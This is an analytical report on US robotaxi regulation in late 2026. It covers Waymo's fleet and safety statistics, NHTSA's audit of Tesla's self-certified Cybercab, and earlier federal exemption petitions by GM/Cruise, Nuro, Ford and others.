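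With the Ojai, Waymo has left much of F to Zeekr. According to 凤凰网, the finished vehicle should cost less than half as much as the Jaguar robotaxi, and its driving hardware costs less than $20,000. Both figures are second-hand, and the first is a forecast. Zoox's cost per vehicle is not public, so outsiders can't tell which of the two purpose-built designs is cheaper.

The price of an Ojai depends heavily on import duty. AutoGuide gives the tariff as about 127.5%, while AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis* gives it as 102.5%. The 25-point gap is probably the general duty on imported cars that the United States introduced in 2025. Every $10,000 of the factory price becomes $22,750 after duty at the higher rate and $20,250 at the lower rate.

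Waymo also depends on carmakers whose plans it does not control. Jaguar discontinued the I-Pace in 2024, and Waymo received its last ones in 2025, according to Gizmodo. The replacement comes from Zeekr, in China. A federal rule due to take effect in 2027 bars Chinese software and hardware for connectivity and automated driving, so the Zeekr vehicles arrive without Chinese connectivity equipment or sensors. Workers in Mesa, Arizona, then install Waymo's own, according to Kothari's *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time*. Waymo is also adding the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which Hyundai assembles in the United States. *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, a Road to Autonomy newsletter, describes Waymo's lack of its own factory as its main weakness against Tesla.

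So far, buying vehicles has been faster than building them. By August Waymo had imported more than 3,200 Zeekr vehicles, about 30 times Zoox's fleet. The delay was in finishing the vehicles and getting them onto the road. Only about 300 were carrying passengers when Waymo opened the Ojai to everyone, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026).

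### Fleet, cities and rides in late 2026

| Measure | Figure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet, October 2026 | About 4,000 vehicles | Press report |
| Largest city fleets, September 2026 | San Francisco over 1,200, Los Angeles over 900, Phoenix over 500 | Outside estimate by Bloomberg |
| Paid rides | 500,000 a week, reached in March 2026 | Company claim |
| Driverless rides in California, September 2026 | 1,528,823, or about 357,000 a week | State data |
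| Capacity of the Mesa plant | Tens of thousands of vehicles a year | Company target |
| Fleet planned for the end of 2027 | 20,000 vehicles | Press report |

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives the fleet total and the plan for 2027, and reports that Waymo would use part of a $5 billion loan to pay for the expansion. To meet the plan, Waymo would have to add more than 250 vehicles a week for over 14 months. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which looks doubtful because it required Waymo to double its fleet in about ten weeks.

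Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city, so Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates, which add up to a little over 3,600 vehicles and fit the October total. By those estimates, Waymo has more than eleven times as many robotaxis in San Francisco alone as Zoox has in total.

Sources disagree about how many places Waymo serves. In mid-November, Aguilar Prieto counted 13 operating areas (*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026), while Potter counted 15 metropolitan areas (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo is also expanding within its existing cities. In late October it added nearly 250 square miles across five of them within a week, according to Lambert (*Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

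Waymo's figure of 500,000 paid rides a week dates from March, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* (2026), and is probably too low now. Bloomberg estimates that California has between 50 and 60 percent of the fleet. If the cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, the national total in September would have been between 600,000 and 700,000 rides a week. Waymo is aiming for one million a week.

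Despite Waymo's high ridership, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in the state data that nearly half of the miles its cars drive have no passenger on board. An empty mile uses almost as much electricity and causes almost as much wear as a paid one, and neither a cheaper vehicle nor removing the steering wheel reduces the number of empty miles.

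### Waymo's safety results

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 90 times the distance Zoox had reported by August. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes over that distance with the crashes it would expect from human drivers in the same places. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages in that comparison.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
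|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An air bag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury reported | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company with an ADS, and it counts them whoever was at fault. For the human figure it starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties it serves, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. The percentage is

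reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)

For crashes with any injury, the rates are 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles, which gives 82%.

Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are never reported to police. This adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy air bags.

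The most striking result, on serious injuries, is based on only three crashes. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from roughly 85% to 99%. Even the low end would be a large improvement. The result has also held up as the mileage has grown. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, by Hawkins, reported a 92% reduction at 170 million miles, and Quartz (2026) reported 94% at 220 million. Deaths are still too rare to judge, because at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over 271 million miles.

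Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used a method published in peer-reviewed journals, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised this openness and hoped other companies would do the same, but Zoox has published nothing comparable.

Critics mainly object to what the comparison leaves out. Hawkins reported that some safety advocates call the data incomplete, and analysts pointed out in Quartz that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The human average, like Zoox's benchmark, includes drunk drivers, and it also includes old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That answer is fair if the question is whether Waymo's cars make a city's streets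 safer.

A crash count also misses dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision, and crashes that a Waymo causes between two other cars without touching either. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter reported that the department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its safety comparison covers only surface streets, so the 95% figure doesn't measure safety on freeways.

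## Tesla's Cybercab, certified without an exemption

Like Zoox's vehicle, Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no manual controls, but Tesla certified the car itself and did not ask NHTSA for an exemption. Tesla began charging for rides in Austin on 3 September 2026, 24 days after the date Zoox had set for its first fares.

The Cybercab, which Tesla first showed in 2024, is a small two-door car with a single motor driving the front wheels. EVXL's *Tesla Cybercab Clears EPA Certification* (2026) lists 219 horsepower, a weight of less than 3,200 pounds and a usable range of over 300 miles. The Environmental Protection Agency's certificate covers emissions and energy use, so it doesn't show whether the car meets the FMVSS. The Cybercab relies on cameras alone, whereas Zoox and Waymo also use radar and lidar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has promised to sell it for less than $30,000, according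 to WardsAuto.

### Why Tesla did not ask for an exemption

Tesla designed the Cybercab for a scale that the exemption law does not allow. In July 2026 it told shareholders that its Austin factory could build more than 125,000 a year. At that rate, Tesla would use up a year's allowance of 2,500 exempted vehicles in about a week. The company expects the Cybercab to replace the Model Y, its ordinary SUV, in the robotaxi service and to become "the largest volume vehicle in the fleet over time", as quoted in Axios' *Tesla's earnings rise, but AI expenses are adding up* (2026). Musk has talked of two million Cybercabs in the United States, which would take 800 years to build under the exemption limit. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, advised some skepticism about that number because Tesla has often missed its targets.

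Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, said no when asked on an April 2026 earnings call whether the cap would apply. Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) called the cap workable for a niche pilot program but a "dealbreaker" for mass production.

The cap does not fully explain the choice, because Tesla did not come near it in 2026. Texas had registered 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, so Tesla could have launched under an exemption and kept adding cars for some months. But if its application had taken as long as Zoox's, Tesla would have had to file by about October 2025 to start in September 2026. It would also have had to tell NHTSA that the car did not meet the standards, and it could hardly have certified the same car as compliant while it waited.

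An exemption would also have come with conditions like Zoox's. Tesla wants to sell Cybercabs to private buyers, and those conditions would make little sense for them.

### The launch and the audit

A single Cybercab prototype came off the line in February 2026 and volume production began in April, according to Quartz (2026), which also reported that Tesla was assembling a version with a steering wheel. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Cybercab production has started despite delays in unsupervised driving* (2026) reported that Musk confirmed the start of production on the April call.

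On 3 September Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto Austin's streets and held an event for invited guests (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*). Paid rides began the same day, according to Potter in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, and WardsAuto also reported that Tesla was charging in Austin.

NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002 that day and announced it the next day, when Tesla's shares fell nearly 6 percent. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, far more than the 45 Cybercabs Tesla had permission to run in Texas at the time. Gear Live's *Tesla Said the Cybercab Is Legal. NHTSA Wants to See the Homework* (2026) noted that no crash prompted the audit. Condon wrote that regulators investigate only certifications they believe might violate federal rules.

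In its announcement, NHTSA said it was working on eight changes to the standards, including those on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and hoped to finish in the coming months. Until then, it wrote, "existing standards remain in force".

A week after the audit query, NHTSA sent Tesla a legal demand, *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), which gave the company until 30 September to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) dated the order to 10 September and counted 21 requests. NHTSA asked how Tesla had decided which standards applied, how it had tested the car against each one, and where it planned to expand. It also demanded any evidence that the car did not comply, including results from tests that Tesla had dismissed as invalid.

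News reports correctly gave the maximum penalty for an inadequate answer as $139 million, but the fine is at most $27,874 a day, so Tesla would have to withhold an adequate answer for more than 13 years to reach it. The oath is probably a stronger incentive, because a person who falsifies or withholds information can face up to 15 years in prison.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks. NHTSA gave it 30 days, moving the deadline to 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Rivers (2026) reported on 6 November in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla had replied, but that the public version was one sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information.

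NHTSA had announced no finding against the Cybercab by 23 October, when EconoTimes reported on the audit, and none was public in early December. Tesla took the Cybercab to Dallas in the third week of November without waiting for a finding. The Daily Car News reported in *Tesla expands driverless Cybercab service to Dallas, its second city* (2026) that the company had still not explained how the car meets the federal standards.

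### Can a rule about a pedal apply to a car without one?

Tesla's reply is confidential, so outsiders have to infer its argument from NHTSA's questions and from what the company has told investors. Tesla says publicly that the Cybercab meets every applicable standard. Lambert expects it to argue mainly that rules for cars with human drivers were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself.

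The argument depends on the word "applicable". A manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the applicable standards, so a standard that does not apply cannot make the certificate false. The Cybercab has no steering controls, so by the federal definition nobody in it is a driver. On this reading, rules meant to give the driver a rear view or a way to brake do not apply to it, and a rule about brake pedals covers only cars that have them, just as a rule about sunroofs would cover only cars with sunroofs. Adding a pedal just to satisfy the text might even make the car less safe, since a passenger could step on it.

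The Cybercab breaks no federal rule by lacking an accelerator pedal. Cannon (2026) reported in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* that NHTSA had confirmed that no federal standard requires one.

The brake pedal, however, poses a problem because of a sentence in Standard No. 135, which Rivers quoted: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." This sentence specifies how the brakes must be activated, and the Cybercab has brakes, whereas a conditional rule would specify how a pedal must work only if the car has one. The standard covers passenger cars and makes no exception for those that drive themselves. NHTSA seems to have had such scope clauses in mind when it asked Tesla to list any standard that the regulations apply to passenger cars but that Tesla thinks does not apply to the Cybercab.

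Tesla could reply that a literal reading leads to a silly result, and that NHTSA has interpreted its rules by their purpose before. But NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* describes a proposal to "eliminate the mandate for manual brake pedals" in vehicles that only an ADS drives, which implies that the mandate applies to them now. NHTSA's proposed exception for wipers implies the same about the wiper rule.

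NHTSA's questions touched on at least five standards. Judged by wording and purpose, the argument fits some of them much better than others.

| Standard | What NHTSA asked Tesla | How well the argument fits |
|---|---|---|
| No. 101, controls and displays | Does the car have the required controls, warning lights and indicators? | Well, where the rule only places a control within a driver's reach |
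| No. 102, transmission | Does the car display its shift position, and how? | Fairly well, since the display informs a driver |
| No. 108, lamps | Does turning a steering wheel cancel the turn signal? | Fairly well, since the car has no wheel to turn |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Does the car have mirrors and a rearview image, or does Tesla think the rule does not apply? | Less well, since the text requires mirrors on passenger cars |
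| No. 135, brakes | How does the car comply without a foot control? | Badly |

Tesla's certification is wrong if the Cybercab does not meet even one standard that applies to it, however good Tesla's argument is about the others.

Tesla may instead have based the certification on temporary manual controls. NHTSA described the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, and in the Special Order it asked Tesla to confirm whether a person could drive the car with temporary ones. A detachable wheel and pedals would be useful for moving cars around a factory or running a brake test that calls for a driver. If Tesla used them only as test equipment, it did something similar to Zoox, which adapted several test procedures to a vehicle without controls.

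Tesla has a harder problem if it counted the temporary controls as the equipment that the standards require. The same law that obliges Waymo to leave the Jaguar's mirrors in working order forbids Tesla from knowingly disabling required equipment, and NHTSA asked how removing the controls was consistent with that law. Tesla probably cannot both count the controls toward compliance and remove them before the first passenger gets in.

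### Zoox's attempt and Tesla's

In 2022, Zoox made much the same argument as Tesla, but its case took a different course and ended with a report of apparent noncompliances and a settlement.

| | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Special order | 6 September 2022, 20 questions | 10 September 2026, 21 requests |
| Audit query opened | About eight months after certification | On the first day of commercial service |
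| Vehicles covered at the start | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Service to the public at the time | None | Paid rides |
| Public part of the reply | The general argument, with most details redacted | One sentence |
| The standards | Not yet under revision for cars without a brake pedal | NHTSA working on eight changes |

The secrecy makes Tesla's case harder to assess than Zoox's was. Tesla may have a better argument than Zoox had, perhaps based on an undisclosed feature of the car, but there is no public evidence that it does.

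Tesla's regulator is already changing the rules, which Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* considered the big difference from Zoox's situation four years earlier. Tesla is betting either that its reading of the standards will survive the audit or that Washington will change them before the dispute matters. Moravy told investors that Tesla had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years and had "a great relationship" with its head, Jonathan Morrison. "I don't want to say we're in lockstep," he said, "but I feel like we have a partner there."

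Zoox's experience is a reason to discount this. Zoox had also told NHTSA of its plans in advance, and the agency still insisted on an exemption, even under the Trump administration. NHTSA's leaders evidently want cars without pedals on the road, but so far they have wanted to allow them through exemptions or rule changes.

### Does Zoox's exemption help Tesla?

Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, published in August 2026 before the Cybercab entered service, argued that the grant should make Tesla more confident about certifying its own car. It cited NHTSA's statement that the agency has no authority to demand a higher level of safety from the driving software when deciding on an exemption. Rob Grant, a former executive at the driverless-vehicle companies Cruise and Aurora who now co-leads the research firm AUTNMY AI, said the statement put on record that "ADS performance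 is not a central consideration of meeting the standards." In his view, this means the certification no longer raises any question about how well Tesla's camera-only system performs.

Grant is right about the software, but the weak point in Tesla's certification is the equipment. Zoox's exemption counts against Tesla here. An exemption from a rule that does not apply would have no effect, so NHTSA must have thought that the rules on brake pedals and mirrors bind a passenger car without a driver. In *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, Stan (2026) contrasts Zoox, which petitioned and got approval, with Tesla, which certified itself and was then investigated.

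Tesla can answer that Zoox had stopped contesting the point by the time it applied for an exemption, so NHTSA never had to rule on it. An agency may also grant a requested exemption even if the need for it is debatable. This answer holds for the grant alone, but it is less persuasive given the 2024 inspection, when NHTSA listed the missing pedal and mirrors as apparent noncompliances while Zoox was still defending its certification.

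The grant could help Tesla in a different way. NHTSA has now found that a vehicle without a pedal, mirrors or wipers can be at least as safe overall as a compliant one, so it would be awkward for the agency to claim a few months later that the Cybercab is dangerous because it lacks a pedal. That makes an emergency order against Tesla less likely and would strengthen any later request for leniency. But the finding covered only Zoox's vehicle, and the case for replacing its mirrors relied partly on combining cameras with radar and lidar, so Tesla would have to show that cameras alone are enough.

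So the grant weakens Tesla's claim that the car complies and makes NHTSA less likely to punish the company severely if the car does not.

### How the audit could end

NHTSA could accept the certification. Tesla could then build as many Cybercabs as it liked, and every other manufacturer could use the same argument. But the agency would have to explain why Zoox needed an exemption from rules that did not apply, and why the agency was rewriting those rules. NHTSA seems more likely to accept parts of the argument, such as the part about turn signals, than all of it.

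If NHTSA finds that the car does not comply, Tesla would normally have to recall it, which means notifying owners and then repairing the vehicle, replacing it or refunding the price. Tesla recalled Cybertrucks from the 2024 to 2026 model years because their front parking lights might be too bright for Standard No. 108, according to NHTSA's *Front Parking Lights May Be Too Bright/FMVSS 108* (2025). A missing brake pedal is a bigger fault and much harder to fix. Tesla has built Cybercabs with a steering wheel, so a conversion may be possible, but it would defeat the purpose of the design.

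Deploying a noncompliant car also carries a penalty. The law counts each vehicle as a separate violation, and the penalty per vehicle equals the daily rate in the Special Order, so the total for the 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas would be about $31 million. Tesla could more easily pay that than take the fleet out of service.

A manufacturer can avoid a recall by persuading NHTSA that a noncompliance is inconsequential to safety. Tesla has tried this before, as NHTSA's *Tesla, Inc., Receipt of Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2025) shows. The equivalence finding for Zoox would be useful in such a petition. But the procedure helps only with existing vehicles. In a notice about a Ford petition, printed next to Tesla's, NHTSA wrote that its decision would not lift the ban on distributors and dealers selling the noncompliant vehicles they still held.

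Tesla could also apply for an exemption late, as Zoox did. NHTSA's interim rule of July 2026 would let an exemption cover Cybercabs already built. But an application would probably take months, and a Part 555 exemption would impose the annual cap that Tesla set out to avoid. By late November, Tesla had already registered enough Cybercabs in Texas alone to reach 44 percent of that cap. A demonstration exemption would avoid the cap but would probably rule out fares, as Zoox's did.

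The remaining possibility, which looks the most likely, is that NHTSA changes the standards before the dispute is resolved. New standards normally apply to vehicles built after they take effect, so they would not make the earlier certifications correct, but they would leave the agency little reason to pursue those certifications. NHTSA took 29 months to close its audit of Zoox and never made a final ruling. An audit of the same length would keep the Cybercab case open until February 2029, and the agency hopes to finish its rule changes well before then.

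Temporary controls could complicate even that. According to Cannon, the proposed brake rule covers vehicles designed exclusively for an ADS, and vehicles that still allow human driving must keep their manual brakes. Tesla would have to be sure that a car with attachable controls counts as designed exclusively for an ADS.

Moravy said in October that Tesla was trying to get the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, while Musk said the company would keep most of them, according to Hogan in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. As long as Tesla owns every car, it can take them all off the road in a day and owes nobody a refund. Once it starts selling them, a finding of noncompliance would also be a problem for its customers.

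### How ready Tesla's driving system was

Tesla needed no federal approval, so it could start once it had cars to deploy, software it trusted and permission from Texas. It developed the software in ordinary Teslas. In May 2025, NHTSA sent the company a nine-page letter of questions. Insurance Journal (2025) described the letter as routine for a regulator, although it could have delayed the launch of the Austin service. Tesla opened the service the next month with Model Y cars and human monitors, and began removing the monitors in January 2026.

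Those cars let Tesla collect fares and improve its software before the new vehicle was ready, just as the Jaguars had let Waymo do. Condon reported that by the time the Cybercab launched, Tesla had been selling rides in Austin for more than a year and had expanded to five other cities in Texas and Florida.

Texas required relatively little of Tesla. Under a 2025 state law, a company needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it runs driverless vehicles commercially. It gets this largely through its own declarations, for example that its vehicles can obey traffic law, are insured, have a recording device, and can stop safely on their own if the ADS fails. It must also give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state does not examine how well the software drives. Texas law also calls for the automated system to comply with federal standards,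 so an NHTSA finding against the Cybercab could put Tesla's state authorization at risk.

California has stricter rules than Texas and Florida, and human drivers still supervise the cars in Tesla's service there, according to Kothari. Tesla can therefore run driverless cars in Texas and Florida with software that has not qualified for driverless use in California.

Tesla's public record of driving without monitors is short. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'* put Waymo more than 200 million miles ahead at the time of the launch. Tesla later published its first robotaxi safety report. 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) cites the report's figure of 608,130 miles without monitors in Dallas between 22 January and 18 October. Only Austin had more, so the two cities together must have passed 1.2 million miles, mostly in Model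 Y cars.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told shareholders in July that the service had had "zero notable incidents" across six cities. He took this as proof that cameras alone are enough and that the "so-called experts" who wanted lidar and radar were wrong. He did not define "notable." If it covered every injury, a clean record over a million miles would be a good sign, because human drivers would have about four injury crashes over that distance at the rate Waymo uses for its own cities. A million miles is too few to judge deaths.

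Condon listed three federal investigations of Tesla's driving software that give some grounds for doubt. NHTSA is examining the software's role in several crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It is also investigating dozens of incidents in which Teslas ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and why the company apparently failed to report crashes promptly. The red-light cases involve partial self-driving software that a person is supposed to supervise, so they are not direct evidence about the robotaxis. The visibility cases may be more relevant, because radar or lidar would help most in fog and glare. The Cybercab has neither, and nobody on board can take over if its cameras miss something.

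On 23 September, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries. The agency opened the petition on 9 October to decide whether to investigate, an early step that doesn't indicate whether the allegation is true. If it is true, the fault is in the software rather than the car.

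None of this slowed the expansion. According to EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026), Tesla had a few Cybercabs on the road on the first day and said by 11 October that more than 300 were serving Austin. Later counts come from the state register.

| Date | Cybercabs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | 45 | Authorized in Texas |
| 11 October | Over 300 | In service in Austin, according to Tesla |
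| End of October | 573 | Registered in Texas |
| 17 November | 773 | Registered in Texas |
| Late November | 1,107 | Registered in Texas |

On 17 November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the register, compared with Waymo's 1,321. The Cybercab had just overtaken the Model Y as the most numerous Tesla model on the register. By the end of the month Tesla had registered more than ten times as many Cybercabs as Zoox had robotaxis in service at the time of its exemption.

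A registered car may not be carrying passengers, as 凤凰网 pointed out. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported that riders had logged only 518 different Cybercabs. Riders will have missed some, and many of the other unlogged cars were probably too new to have picked anyone up, since Tesla had registered 285 on 26 November alone.

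## Exemption requests from GM, Ford, Nuro and Robomart

Between January 2018 and July 2026, NHTSA received at least seven applications for Part 555 exemptions for self-driving vehicles. It granted Nuro's in 2020 and Zoox's in 2026. It has not publicly refused any of the others. Applicants gave up on some, and the rest were still open in 2026.

| Applicant | Vehicle | Filed | Standards at issue | Outcome |
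|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors (GM) | Car based on the Chevrolet Bolt, with no steering wheel or pedals | January 2018 | Parts of 16 | GM withdrew the petition in 2020 |
| Nuro | R2X, a delivery vehicle that carries no people | 23 October 2018 | Three requirements of No. 500 | Granted on 11 February 2020 |
| Ford | Hybrid with controls for trained operators only | 28 July 2021 | Parts of seven | Ford withdrew the petition on 13 February 2023 |
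| GM | Cruise Origin, a six-passenger robotaxi | 17 February 2022 | Parts of six | No decision before GM halted the vehicle in July 2024 |
| HOLON | Automated bus for 15 passengers | 28 August 2024 | Parts of seven | No public decision by early December 2026 |
| Zoox | Four-seat robotaxi | 22 August 2025 | Parts of eight | Granted on 30 July 2026 |
| Robomart | Low-speed delivery vehicle | By July 2026 | Several requirements of No. 500 | Under review on 30 July 2026 |

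### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Nuro had the easiest case. Its R2X, a small electric vehicle with no seats and a top speed of 25 mph, is legally a low-speed vehicle, a class that NHTSA created in 1998 for the golf-cart-sized cars then appearing on public roads. Such vehicles have to meet only Standard No. 500, which does not require a steering wheel or pedals. Nuro needed exemptions from rules on mirrors, windshield glass and how long the backup camera image may stay on. It did not need one to leave out the steering wheel and pedals, although Gazetteer SF wrote that it had received "a steering wheel and pedal exemption".

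In *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), NHTSA compared two nearly identical versions of the R2X, one with the required items and one without, to see whether omitting them made the vehicle less safe. Mirrors have no use on a driverless vehicle, and they stick out where they might hit someone. The windshield rule protects occupants, and the R2X carries none. The camera image has to switch off so that it doesn't distract a human driver, which isn't a concern when software is driving.

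Zoox could make the argument about mirrors but not the one about glass, since its passengers sit behind the windshields. Nuro also had an earlier model, the R1, which apparently met the standard and had already made deliveries in Arizona, so NHTSA could compare the R2X with an existing vehicle. The agency still took almost 16 months to approve the R2X, even though it carried no passengers who could be injured.

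### GM's 2018 petition

GM asked permission to build up to 2,500 driverless cars a year for two years and run them in its own ride-hailing fleets. The car was a Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel, gear selector or pedals. Because GM started from an ordinary car, its design conflicted with rules on steering columns, stability control, tire pressure warnings and side impacts, as well as those on brakes and mirrors.

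GM told NHTSA that "exemption" was a misnomer because its car would achieve the purpose of every rule by a different design. Zoox reasoned in much the same way when it certified its robotaxi in 2022, but GM made the argument in a petition to the agency and did not use it to certify the car.

NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2019) calls the request "an important case of first impression". The agency had never had to compare a vehicle driven by software with one driven by a person. GM relied on the grounds for new safety features and low-emission vehicles, rather than the overall safety ground that Zoox later used, and NHTSA asked the public which ground fitted best.

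The agency spent 15 months on GM's petition before it asked for comments, according to Just Auto's *Cruise to seek US regulatory approval for hands-free driving*. It published the notices for GM and Nuro on the same day, 19 March 2019, although GM had filed nine months before Nuro. The agency answered Nuro within a year of that date but never answered GM. In October 2020 Cruise announced that GM would withdraw the petition and seek approval for a new vehicle, the Origin, according to The Star's *Cruise, GM to seek US okay for self-driving vehicle* (2020).

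### The Cruise Origin

GM's Origin is the closest precedent for Zoox's robotaxi. It was about the size of an SUV, with two facing rows of seats, sliding doors on both sides and no manual controls. GM promised that it and Cruise would keep every Origin for its whole life.

GM's list of standards had become much shorter. The 2022 petition named nine, and NHTSA considered three of them unnecessary because of its new rule on occupant protection. The remaining six did not include No. 135, the brake standard, which is the rule that has caused Zoox and Tesla the most trouble. GM probably left it out because it covers vehicles with a gross weight rating of up to 3,500 kg, and the Origin's was 3,640 kg.

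NHTSA asked for comments after five months and extended the comment period by 30 days when five parties requested more time. GM and Cruise sent further answers in March 2023. That August, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA that it knew of no state or federal agency collecting data on the new hazards of driverless cars. The city wanted NHTSA to require such data as a condition of any approval, and described "Street Interference Incidents" involving driverless cars.

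The agency still seemed close to a decision. Its acting head, Ann Carlson, said in a speech that it would decide soon, according to Automotive Dive. Cruise said in September 2023 that approval was days away.

In October a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just struck, and dragged her 20 feet. California revoked Cruise's permit for driverless cars, although the robotaxi was a converted Bolt and not an Origin. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into GM Cruise self-driving vehicles over pedestrian risks* (2025), and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

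The false report probably hurt the petition more than the crash did. NHTSA planned to supervise the Origin largely through Cruise's own reports. Its draft conditions would have required Cruise to report any crash within 24 hours, with a detailed timeline of the 30 seconds before it. Those conditions would have been of little use if the agency could not trust Cruise to describe its crashes honestly.

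GM then paused production of the Origin after Cruise had already built hundreds, which led to a charge of $583 million, according to Carrier Management. In July 2024 it dropped the Origin in favor of the next Chevrolet Bolt. A GM spokesperson, quoted in a Reuters report on WDEZ, said that the Bolt would be cheaper and would avoid an "uncertain path to regulatory compliance". NHTSA had still not acted on the petition. In December GM stopped funding robotaxi development, expecting to save more than $1 billion a year, according to *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* (Panday, 2024).

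Cruise lost its best chance of being first because NHTSA was slow to review the petition, which it had held for more than 19 months when the crash happened. If the agency had moved as fast as it later did for Zoox, GM would have had its answer in January 2023, about nine months before the crash. Cruise was already charging for rides in converted cars by August 2023, so it might well have been the first company to charge for rides in a vehicle without manual controls.

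An exemption probably could not have kept the service going. California would still have revoked Cruise's permit, and NHTSA could have revoked the exemption if Cruise had broken the reporting terms. Approval therefore did not come in late 2023 or 2024 because of the crash and the false report, and it never came later because GM withdrew. GM's complaint about regulation is fair but incomplete. GM made it nine months after the crash, when Cruise had fired many of its top executives and laid off more than a quarter of its staff, and the company had other reasons to save money.

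### Ford's petition

Ford planned a hybrid for ride-hailing and deliveries that could drive itself or let a trained employee drive it with unconventional controls. Only the employee could switch modes, and only while the car was standing still. The controls would not work when the software was driving with passengers on board.

Ford said that its car would meet every standard in manual mode but still asked for an exemption to cover automated driving. According to NHTSA's *Ford Motor Company—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2022), the seven standards at issue included No. 135, because a passenger would have no working brake pedal. Ford's caution does not bind other companies, but it suggests that Tesla would be taking a bold position if it relied on temporary controls to certify the Cybercab.

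Ford applied on the same legal ground as Zoox, overall safety, and did not ask to be exempted from the crash protection standards. NHTSA met with the company three times between August and October 2021 but did not ask for comments until almost a year after Ford filed.

Argo AI, which was developing Ford's driving software, announced in October 2022 that it would shut down. Ford withdrew its petition in February 2023. It said in a letter, quoted by Shepardson in *Ford withdraws petition seeking U.S. approval to deploy self-driving vehicles*, that the road to profitable autonomous vehicles at scale "will be a long one". Ford preferred to work on partial automation systems, which "do not require an exemption".

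A faster review would probably not have changed this. If NHTSA had taken eleven months, Ford would have received its exemption in June 2022, four months before Argo closed and left Ford without a software partner.

### HOLON and Robomart

HOLON, based in Germany, applied for an exemption a year before Zoox. Its bus has no steering wheel and has room for nine people sitting and six standing. In an emergency, an employee can move it using limited manual controls, but only at about 4 mph. Like Zoox, HOLON relied on the overall safety ground and argued that most of the rules assume a human driver.

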